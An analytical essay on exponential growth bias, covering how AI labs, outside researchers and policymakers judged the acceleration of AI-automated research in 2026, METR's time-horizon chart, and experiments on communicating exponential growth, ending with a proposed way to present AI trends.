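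Anthropic published the 26% figure in September in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. Waldvogel (2026), in *Anthropic says its chatbot Claude is taking over the work of building*, reports that the share had been zero in February. Extrapolating from these two figures requires care, because a percentage growth rate cannot be calculated from zero and a share cannot rise above 100%. A straight line would reach 100% in spring 2028, but the last tasks may be the hardest to hand over, or the process may speed up in the middle as logistic growth does. Anthropic also said that Claude did not operate fully autonomously at any point.

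Anthropic's August risk report is the closest thing to a test of whether insiders underestimate acceleration. According to Brinsa, the company wrote in the public version that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, it put its central estimate just below 2 and called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators.

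Exponential growth bias does not explain why the public version sounded firmer, since Anthropic's researchers evidently knew that the true figure might be above 2, and the company chose what to disclose. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

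By early November, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and said in its filing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. A company selling shares has legal reasons to mention risks and an incentive to promote its technology. Either could explain the change in wording, as could three more months of progress.

### Outside researchers

Researchers outside AI companies rely on public models, published benchmarks and whatever information the companies release. Most of them understand exponential growth, so they are more likely to use an old growth rate or miss a change in it than to forget compounding. They also risk system neglect, for example by reacting too strongly to one report about one company. Those who have published forecasts may be reluctant to revise them because they want to protect their reputations.

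Changing one's mind a lot after reading METR's assessment does not necessarily reveal an earlier mistake, although Mowshowitz argues that it does. A forecaster who gave a doubling a 15% chance would be surprised to see it, but events with a 15% chance do happen. The mistake would be clearer if the forecaster had ignored evidence already available, such as the speedup of at least 1.5 that Anthropic reported six weeks earlier. Greenblatt's forecast of 1.15 to 1.3 may have referred only to AI's contribution. If so, the comparable figure implied by METR's estimates is about 1.7, still well above the forecast.

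In 2025, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute ran a pilot study of what would follow from a threefold acceleration. METR (2025) noted that some economic models predict years of progress in months if AI automates AI research, while others doubt the effects would be so dramatic.

The pilot's reference period ran from 2018 to the start of 2024, so it ended before that year's speedup. If progress became 1.9 times as fast in April 2024, and Anthropic's progress then became another 1.9 times as fast, the combined speedup is about 3.6 times. Replacing the second figure with METR's 1.4 for all developers gives about 2.7. The pace of progress may therefore be close to the pilot's threshold, although METR reports only a doubling and the first speedup probably had little to do with automated research. The calculation is rough because Epoch AI's comparison covers only part of the pilot's reference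 period and the two indexes differ. Two forecasters who expect the same future could give very different answers if one of them forgot which period to compare it with.

The LEAP survey asked about the length of tasks AI can complete, so the experts' cautious answers are only indirect evidence of their views on self-accelerating research.

In July 2025, Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology held a workshop on automated AI research. *When AI Builds AI*, by Newman, Khan and colleagues, describes two views of AI's growing role in research. Some observers see it as a step toward full automation and rapid acceleration, others as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

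A twofold speedup does not settle this disagreement. Suppose AI speeds up a share s of research work by a factor of a, and people do the rest at their old speed. If no work can overlap, the total speedup is

1 / ((1 − s) + s/a)

The table shows two ways to reach the same speedup.

| Share of work that AI speeds up | Speedup of that work | Total speedup now | Highest possible total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
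| 50% | 20 times | 1.9 | 2 |
| 90% | 2.1 times | 1.9 | 10 |

In the first case, research is already almost as fast as it can get unless AI learns to do other kinds of work. In the second, better models could still make it about five times faster. A researcher who thinks judgment makes up half of the job will expect something like the first case, and one who thinks AI can help with nearly everything will expect the second. They can therefore agree on every published number and still disagree about how much research will speed up next year.

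Telling them apart would require data on which tasks AI speeds up and where projects still wait for people, computing power or experimental results. METR saw some of this data at Anthropic, but its analysis of bottlenecks was redacted, so outsiders who expect a slowdown can't check whether the bottlenecks they predict are real.

### Policymakers

Few policymakers have time to study benchmark methods, so they depend on advisers, intelligence briefings and AI companies. In the fall of 2026, the companies gave them conflicting accounts. A government that waits for a second source before acting could wait a long time. It may also react more to a dramatic incident than to a steady trend. No experiment seems to have tested how policymakers judge AI acceleration, so the available evidence is what they say and do in public.

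President Donald Trump's public position on AI changed over the fall. On September 12, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for the industry to slow down, and Waldvogel reports that Trump criticized the proposal. On September 14, Trump called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", according to the Associated Press's *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...* (September 2026). Three weeks later, he announced an AI task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...* (October 2026).

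In early November, Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters's *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). But on November 19, he told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

British Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned on November 30 that AI might soon reach a tipping point at which it improves itself without human direction. In *We need to draw a line in the sand* (November 2026), his office said it planned to seek an international agreement on human control during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (Business Quarter, December 2026) reports that Burnham wanted international principles before a dedicated British law.

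Trump's change of tone doesn't by itself show that he overcame normalcy bias. New information came out during those weeks, including Anthropic's 26% figure and METR's assessment, and an unbiased person would also have responded to it. His statements are also about different things, and someone can consistently believe that AI won't destroy humanity, that some safeguards are worthwhile and that strict regulation would help China. A president may speak differently to voters, companies and foreign governments while believing the same things.

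An observer can't tell from a speech that contains no probabilities whether a leader updated too little or too much, because that requires knowing how likely the leader thought acceleration was before and after the new evidence. Suppose a leader moved from 10% to 40% after reading METR's assessment. The odds would have risen sixfold, from 1:9 to 2:3. That update would be correct if METR was six times as likely to report these findings when AI research was accelerating itself as when it was not.

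A steady tone would not prove good judgment either, because a leader who dismissed the risk in both September and December might have examined the evidence closely and found it weak, or might not have examined it at all.

Plans are a better guide to what policymakers believe, but incentives affect plans too. Burnham spoke of a tipping point that could be near and proposed negotiations that would run into 2027, while Cotra's simplest extrapolation has superintelligence arriving within a year. Even a government that took this possibility seriously might choose negotiations over faster action alone, because Britain hosts only part of the industry and a British law would not bind laboratories in California or China. An international agreement could be the better choice even for someone in a hurry. It would look more like normalcy bias if the government accepted the short timeline, could take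 a useful measure alone, and put it off without giving a reason.

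## Correcting the errors, and presenting AI trends

In the disease experiment, most people who predicted case numbers for the faster outbreak guessed too low, yet when asked afterward, most expected others to guess too low. Because awareness of the bias protects people so poorly, researchers have tried changing how they word growth figures, how they ask people to work out an answer, and which charts or projections they show. Most studies measured the effect within minutes. The main exception is a six-month trial with university employees.

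### Growth rates, doubling times and time gained

In *How to better communicate the exponential growth of infectious diseases*, Martin Schonger and Daniela Sele gave 459 Swiss students the same scenario in one of four wordings. A country has 974 cases of a disease, which grow by 26% a day, or by 9% a day if people take precautions. Some students read these growth rates, and others read the equivalent doubling times of three and eight days. Some estimated how many cases the precautions would avoid in 30 days, and others how much longer the country would take to reach a million cases.

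| Wording of growth | Benefit to estimate | Median answer | Correct answer | Share who underestimated the benefit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Growth rates | Cases avoided | 8,600 | 986,330 | 94% |
| Doubling times | Cases avoided | 82,000 | 984,271 | 87% |
| Growth rates | Days gained | 60 | 50 | 44% |
| Doubling times | Days gained | 50 | 50 | 36% |

Presenting growth as doubling times raised the median estimate of cases avoided almost tenfold, but the estimate was still a twelfth of the correct figure. It helped more with the simpler question of how many cases there would be without precautions. The median answer rose from 15,000 to 256,000 (the correct answer was about a million), and the share of students who answered too low fell from 90% to 67%.

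The median answers about time were much better, probably in part because the question mentioned a million cases, so students did not have to imagine how large the epidemic would become. The last column counts only underestimates as errors, so a student who thought the country would gain 200 days counts as unbiased. Asking about time removed the general tendency to guess too low, but may not have made each student accurate.

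Students undervalued the precautions even more than their own forecasts implied. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele compared each student's estimate of cases avoided with the difference between that student's forecasts for fast and slow growth. When students estimated the cases avoided before making the forecasts, their estimates were about 37% of that difference if they had read growth rates and 14% if they had read doubling times. When they made the forecasts first, the figures were 69% and 81%. Anyone explaining what a slowdown would achieve should therefore probably show the fast and slow growth paths before asking about the gap between them.

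Schonger and Sele suggest converting growth rates into doubling times with the rule of 72, dividing 72 by the percentage growth rate. At 9% a day, the rule correctly gives eight days, but it fails for very fast growth. METR's time horizon has recently grown about tenfold a year, a rise of 900%. The rule gives a doubling time of one month for this, when the true figure is 3.6 months. People who publish AI trends should state the doubling time instead of leaving readers to work it out.

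### Warnings and intermediate steps

*Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing*, by Joris Lammers, Jan Crusius and Anne Gast, reports tests of two kinds of instruction on Americans in March 2020. In one experiment, some participants read three sentences that warned them that many people forget the virus spreads faster each day, and told them that US cases were doubling every three days. Everyone then estimated case numbers for the past week. Those who had read the sentences gave estimates closer to the true curve than those who had read nothing, and they supported social distancing more (p = 0.019). But only they were told the doubling time, so the warning itself may have contributed little.

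The next experiment was a cleaner test, because everyone knew the current number of cases and the doubling time. All participants estimated the number of cases 15 days later, but some first wrote down estimates for days 3, 6, 9 and 12. Their final estimates were on average 2.7 times as high as the other participants', and they were more supportive of distancing and a lockdown (p = 0.024). Lammers and colleagues give p-values for the differences in support, but not how large the differences were.

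Sebastian Jäckle and Felix Ettensperger tested 124 students in November 2020 for *Boosting the Understanding and Approval of Anti-Corona Measures*, a German replication. All the students read that the United States had about 25,000 cases on March 22 and 50,000 three days later, then estimated the number for April 9. Half were also advised to keep doubling the number every three days and were given space to write down the steps. Their estimates were on average 2.4 times as high as the other half's, and their approval of limits on social contact was about 0.8 points higher on a ten-point scale.

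The students' approval of closing restaurants, requiring masks and moving some school lessons online did not clearly change. Jäckle and Ettensperger find it plausible that only approval of contact limits did, because the benefit of reducing contact is the easiest to see. But that result (p = 0.037, or 0.013 with another test) would miss a strict threshold for a study with four outcomes, though only narrowly with the second test, so the 0.8 points may overstate the effect.

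Jäckle and Ettensperger also found that 10% to 15% of the American participants seemed to have answered without reading properly. Many of them apparently gave huge numbers at the earliest steps. Careless answers only add noise in most surveys, but here they raise the average, which can make underestimation look corrected.

Neither team checked whether the effect lasted, but both experiments suggest that working through the doublings helps more than hearing the word "exponential", which German politicians had been repeating for months. Schonger and Sele point out that many people take the word to mean "very fast", and so fail to recognize exponential growth while it is still slow. In an example from *Microbial Primer*, someone puts one drop of water into an empty Olympic swimming pool and doubles the number of drops every ten seconds. After five minutes the pool is about 1.5% full, and a minute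 later it overflows.

### Projected savings

A projection shows people the result of compounding, so they don't have to calculate it. This matters because having a calculator or knowing what compound interest is helps little. In *Misunderstanding Savings Growth*, McKenzie and Liersch asked 99 students what deposits of $400 a month would be worth after 40 years at 10% interest. The answer is about $2.3 million. The median guess was $223,000 without a calculator and $211,200 with one, because most students with calculators added up the deposits and then added 10% once. In another experiment, students who could explain compound interest did no better than those who couldn't.

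McKenzie and Liersch then tested a chart with 276 students. The chart showed how monthly deposits of $100 and $200 grow over 40 years. One group answered questions about how much more 40 years of saving would produce than 20, another answered questions about the size of the deposits, and a third saw no chart. All of them then compared Alan, who saves $100 a month for 40 years, with Bill, who waits 20 years and then saves $300 a month. At 10% interest, Alan ends up with more than twice as much as Bill.

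| Group | Knew that Alan would have more |
| --- | --- |
| Chart, with questions about time | 52% |
| Chart, with questions about deposits | 42% |
| No chart | 34% |

Only the difference between the top and bottom groups was statistically significant. Even in the top group, almost half the students got the answer wrong minutes after studying a chart that showed nearly the same thing.

In another experiment, 250 employees of a large company saw either their current retirement balance (typically $13,886) or a projection of it at age 65 (typically $265,100). Interest in saving more rose among 41% of those who saw the projection and 27% of those who saw the current balance. The average increase in interest did not differ significantly between the groups, and nobody tracked what the employees later saved. McKenzie and Liersch warn that such effects may be short-lived, and recommend showing projections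 immediately before people decide.

Goda, Manchester and Sojourner (2013) measured actual saving in *Do Income Projections Affect Retirement Saving?* They divided nearly 17,000 University of Minnesota employees into four groups by department. The first group received nothing. The second received a brochure with general advice and enrollment instructions, the third received the same brochure with projected account balances, and the fourth received a version that also projected retirement income. The table shows how much more each of these three groups increased its yearly saving than the first.

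| Brochure | Extra yearly saving per employee |
| --- | --- |
| Advice and instructions | $36, not statistically significant |
| Plus projected balances | $60, not statistically significant |
| Plus projected income | $85 |

Over six months, 5.3% of those who received the fullest brochure changed their contributions, compared with 4.1% of those who received nothing. The $85 increase was 3.6% of the average contribution. But the projections did not significantly increase saving compared with the advice alone, so they may have mattered less than the instructions for enrolling.

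The trial is also weak evidence that people save more once they stop underestimating growth. Goda reports in *How Do Retirement Income Projections Affect Saving Behavior?* that people tend to overestimate the retirement income their saving will produce, so some employees may have saved more because the projection was lower than they had hoped.

*What will my account really be worth?* (2014) describes an experiment that randomly varied the retirement age, investment return and example contributions used in retirement projections. It reports that these choices significantly changed how much people saved. A single projection of AI progress may likewise influence policymakers' decisions through an assumed growth rate that they never notice.

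### Linear and logarithmic charts

A logarithmic scale should make exponential growth easy to extend by eye, but only if readers understand the scale. In *The scale of COVID‐19 graphs affects understanding, attitudes, and policy preferences*, Romano, Sotis and colleagues (2020) showed about 2,000 US adults a graph of the country's COVID-19 deaths up to April 18. Half saw a linear scale and half saw a logarithmic one. The percentages below follow from the coefficients in their regressions.

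| | Linear chart | Logarithmic chart |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Knew in which of two periods deaths rose more | 84% | 41% |
| Same question about an invented disease | 92% | 10% |
| Accurate forecast for a week later | 41% | 30% |
| Unreasonable forecast | 53% | 64% |

The 10% is far worse than guessing. Most people evidently read equal heights as equal numbers of deaths, so the scale misled them rather than just confusing them. However, the first two questions favor the linear chart because they are about amounts. A question about whether the percentage growth rate had changed would favor the logarithmic chart.

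People who saw the logarithmic chart also gave higher forecasts, and most of those forecasts were too high. US deaths were no longer growing exponentially by then, and they rose from about 39,000 to 54,000 in the following week.

Romano and colleagues have only weak evidence for their conclusion that the logarithmic chart also made people less worried about the health crisis. In a simple comparison of the two groups, the difference in worry was not significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.08), and the scale had no detectable effect on answers to any of the policy questions. Differences appeared only after the researchers controlled for other variables, including whether people had understood the chart. Because the choice of chart affected understanding, controlling for understanding can create misleading differences, so the simple comparison is more trustworthy.

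Sevi, Mendoza Aviña and colleagues (2020), in *Logarithmic versus Linear Visualizations of COVID-19 Cases Do Not Affect Citizens’ Support*, found no effect on attitudes either. They surveyed 2,500 Canadians, who saw a linear chart, a logarithmic chart or no chart. The three groups gave nearly identical answers about staying at home and about when people would return to work. More than half of all participants gave the stay-at-home rules the maximum score, which left little room for a chart to raise support. Many had probably also seen both kinds of chart in the news.

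*Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, by Florian Hutzler and colleagues, reported the opposite result for forecasting. Its 122 volunteers saw 20 days of an invented epidemic and estimated the cases on day 30. Their estimates were more accurate with logarithmic charts when growth averaged 31% or 34% a day. At faster rates, the main difference was that one kind of linear chart led to less accurate estimates than the rest. Its vertical axis ran to 10,000, but there were fewer than 1,000 cases by day 20, so the curve looked almost flat.

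Two differences probably explain the conflict. Hutzler and colleagues explained logarithmic scales to their participants beforehand, and their invented epidemics, although slowing, were still growing by 22% to 29% a day at the end. Romano and colleagues gave no explanation and used real data from an epidemic in which deaths grew by only about 5% a day over the forecast week. A logarithmic chart therefore seems useful for readers who know how to read it and want to judge a growth rate. Readers who want to know how much something has grown need a linear chart, with an axis that fits the data.

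### Messages about AI

The COVID-19 studies suggest that people can change their minds when they see where growth leads. Messages about AI have had less success in tests, though none of them corrected people's sense of compounding in the same way.

In March 2024, the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang surveyed 2,440 US adults. Three groups were each given a different year, 2026, 2030 or 2060, in which experts expected AI to become capable of replacing workers in many professions. A fourth group read no date. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025), people who read any date became slightly more worried on average, but only the 2060 date raised worry significantly on its own. The dates barely changed support for retraining, a universal basic income or other policies.

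If a lack of urgency were the main obstacle, the 2026 date should have had the largest effect. Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found the 2060 date more credible. That would be ordinary skepticism, and in March 2024 it was reasonable to doubt that AI would replace workers in many professions within two years. The experiment gave people a conclusion without the trend behind it, so it doesn't show how they would respond to the evidence.

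AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* reports a more informal test of about 570 Americans in four rounds. Participants estimated the chance that advanced AI would wipe out or disempower humanity, read one of 11 arguments, and estimated again. In the main round, 20% raised their estimate, 15% lowered it, and the average estimate rose by about 1.3 percentage points.

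One argument, a control, claimed only that AI might contribute a lot to music production. Participants rated it the third most compelling of the 11, but it was the third worst at raising their estimates. How compelling people find an argument is evidently a poor guide to whether it changed their minds.

In the first round, counterarguments appeared below each argument. Of 40 participants, 21 lowered their estimates and seven raised them. The rounds were small and differed in other ways, but the result suggests that when an AI trend is presented together with reasons for doubt, readers may use the doubts to dismiss the trend.

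Better evidence may come from *Anticipating AI* (Fossett, 2026), a registered experiment on how beliefs about technological progress affect decisions about learning. The researchers kept the design secret so participants would not discover it, and scheduled the experiment to end in September 2026.

### When a correction creates false certainty

All the methods that improve people's estimates rely on a known growth law. A savings account with a fixed rate has one, but an epidemic follows one only for a while. For the German students, the "correct" answer for April 9 was 1.6 million cases, which is five doublings from 50,000. The United States actually had fewer than 500,000 confirmed cases that day because growth had slowed, so a student who followed the advice perfectly would have predicted more than three times the actual number.

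A forecast of AI progress can be far off even when the compounding is correct. In February, METR estimated a time horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Doubling that every 3.6 months gives about 75 hours by late November, far above the 27 hours that METR reported. The starting figure was very uncertain and came from an older test.

Errors in the doubling time are worse because their effect grows over time. If the true doubling time is 4.5 months instead of 3.6, the horizon will rise about 40-fold in two years instead of 100-fold. A reader who has just learned to compound may trust the higher figure more than someone who was only guessing would. As *On COVID-19 Modelling* points out, a doubling time makes sense only while growth is exponential, and news reports that give one should mention this.

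A longer doubling time can also falsely reassure people. If the horizon's doubling time rose from 3.6 to 7 months, growth would still be exponential, and the horizon would more than triple every year.

### Misreadings of METR's chart

Readers can easily infer too much from a clear trend such as the one in METR's chart of time horizons. Newspapers, researchers and investors share the chart widely, often without the definitions behind it. The table lists some likely misreadings.

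| Misreading | Correction |
| --- | --- |
| A model with a 27-hour horizon can do any job that takes a person 27 hours. | It succeeds about half the time, on software tasks like METR's. |
| The model works for 27 hours. | A person needs that long. The model is usually much faster. |
| An expert who knows the code would need 27 hours. | METR mostly timed skilled people who were new to the task. |
| The shaded band around the trend covers all the uncertainty. | The original band left out the uncertainty in human times. |
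| The line shows where the horizon is going. | It shows where the horizon has been. Extending it is an assumption. |

The writer Witkin makes some of the same points in *Against the METR graph* and gives further reasons for caution. No model succeeded more than 30% of the time on the messier half of the tasks in METR's 2025 paper. Witkin also identified 35 of the task groups in METR's main set and found that 11 of them had public solutions, which models could have memorized.

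Some of Witkin's other evidence is harder to interpret. METR paid people by the hour, which rewards slow work, although it also paid bonuses for speed. On tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading instructions. Witkin takes this as a sign that METR's human times are too long. But if reading instructions inflates the times for short tasks by a larger percentage than for long ones, the early horizons are the most exaggerated, and true growth has been faster than METR reports. Witkin also argues that experts would reduce the times most on long tasks, which would mean true growth has been slower than METR reports.

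ErnestScribbler's checks changed the doubling time by less than 10%, so Witkin goes too far in concluding that nothing meaningful can be learned from the chart. A reader can reasonably distrust the 27-hour figure and still accept that the horizon has been growing quickly.

Even careful explanations can cause confusion. Fox wrote *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an introduction for policymakers, in early 2026, when the longest time horizon was about 12 hours. Fox shows both chart scales, warns that individual estimates are noisy, and advises readers to watch the slope instead of the latest point. Fox then projects when AI could handle longer tasks if the trend continues, giving 2028 for tasks that take a week, 2029 for a month and 2031 for a year.

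These dates fit a seven-month doubling time if a week means 168 hours. But METR counts working time, so a week-long task takes about 40 hours. A 12-hour horizon that doubles every seven months reaches 40 hours in early 2027, a year before Fox's date. Fox may have used calendar hours or a lower starting point, and readers can't tell which. Forecasters should therefore state their starting value, their doubling time and the number of hours in a "week".

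### A proposed way to present the trend

The presentation below is a proposal. Nobody has tested it, and it could turn out to work worse than METR's existing chart. It begins with a short text:

In November 2026, the best public AI models that METR tested succeeded about half the time on software tasks that take a skilled person up to 27 hours. That task length doubled about every seven months between 2019 and March 2025. It has recently doubled about every 3.6 months, and nobody knows how long this pace will last.

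Two charts follow. The linear one shows only past measurements, and its axis ends at about 30 hours so that the growth so far fills the chart. The logarithmic one shows the same measurements and extends four possible paths a year ahead. Its caption reads, "Each labeled line is ten times as high as the one below it." The chart also has small tick marks between the labeled lines. *Is my visualization better than yours?* describes such marks as especially important on a logarithmic scale. Both charts show the uncertainty in each measurement and mark the date when METR changed its tests.

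A table gives the numbers for the four paths. The last column uses a working month of 167 hours.

| If growth from now on... | After 6 months | After 1 year | After 2 years | Time to reach a working month |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| levels off at 100 hours | 64 hours | 90 hours | 99 hours | never |
| slows to a doubling every 7 months | 49 hours | 89 hours | 291 hours | 18 months |
| keeps doubling every 3.6 months | 86 hours | 272 hours | about 2,700 hours | 9 months |
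| speeds up, with each doubling taking 10% less time than the last | 104 hours | 566 hours | about 194,000 hours | 8 months |

The presentation ends with the limits of the measure:

> These are software tasks with checkable answers. The figure does not show how well AI does messier work or what unreleased models can do. The true figure could be less than half or more than twice this one. The four paths are examples, and they are not equally likely.

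The last column uses time because Schonger and Sele found that people judge time better than amounts. It also shows that returning to a seven-month doubling time would delay AI's ability to do month-long tasks by about nine months.

The table shows when new data will be informative. After six months, the highest path is only about twice as high as the lowest, a difference within the possible measurement error. After a year, the path that levels off and the path that slows down are almost identical, but both are far below the other two. One surprising model next spring should therefore not settle which path AI is on.

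After two years, the bottom row reaches close to a century of full-time work. No existing test could measure that, and something would probably interrupt the growth first. A presenter who removed the row because it looks absurd would hide what the assumption implies. Removing the top row would leave readers with only the paths on which growth continues.

Readers shown four paths may choose the one they like, or take the disagreement as a reason to ignore them all, as some of AI Impacts' participants may have done with the counterarguments. Adding a probability to each path could prevent this, but the probabilities would be rough judgments that look precise.

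A test could randomly assign people to see METR's logarithmic chart alone, the proposal, or the proposal with probabilities. It should include policymakers' staff as well as the general public. Participants would explain what the 27 hours means, calculate the horizon under a stated doubling time, and give their own forecast with a range. About 170 people per group would give the usual 80% chance of detecting a rise in correct explanations from 40% to 55%. The researchers should ask again a month later, because few existing studies checked whether their effects lasted.

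Worry and support for regulation would be poor measures of whether a presentation of AI trends has succeeded. People who understand the trend equally well still disagree about what to do, so a presentation that raises worry may be informing people or just frightening them. In March 2020, by contrast, stronger support for distancing was a sensible response to a better understanding of the epidemic.

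The researchers also shouldn't score the forecasts against a single later measurement. If AI progress happened to speed up, whichever presentation produced the highest forecasts would look best. They should use several trends, including some that have already leveled off, and check whether people forecast more growth where it continued and less where it stopped.
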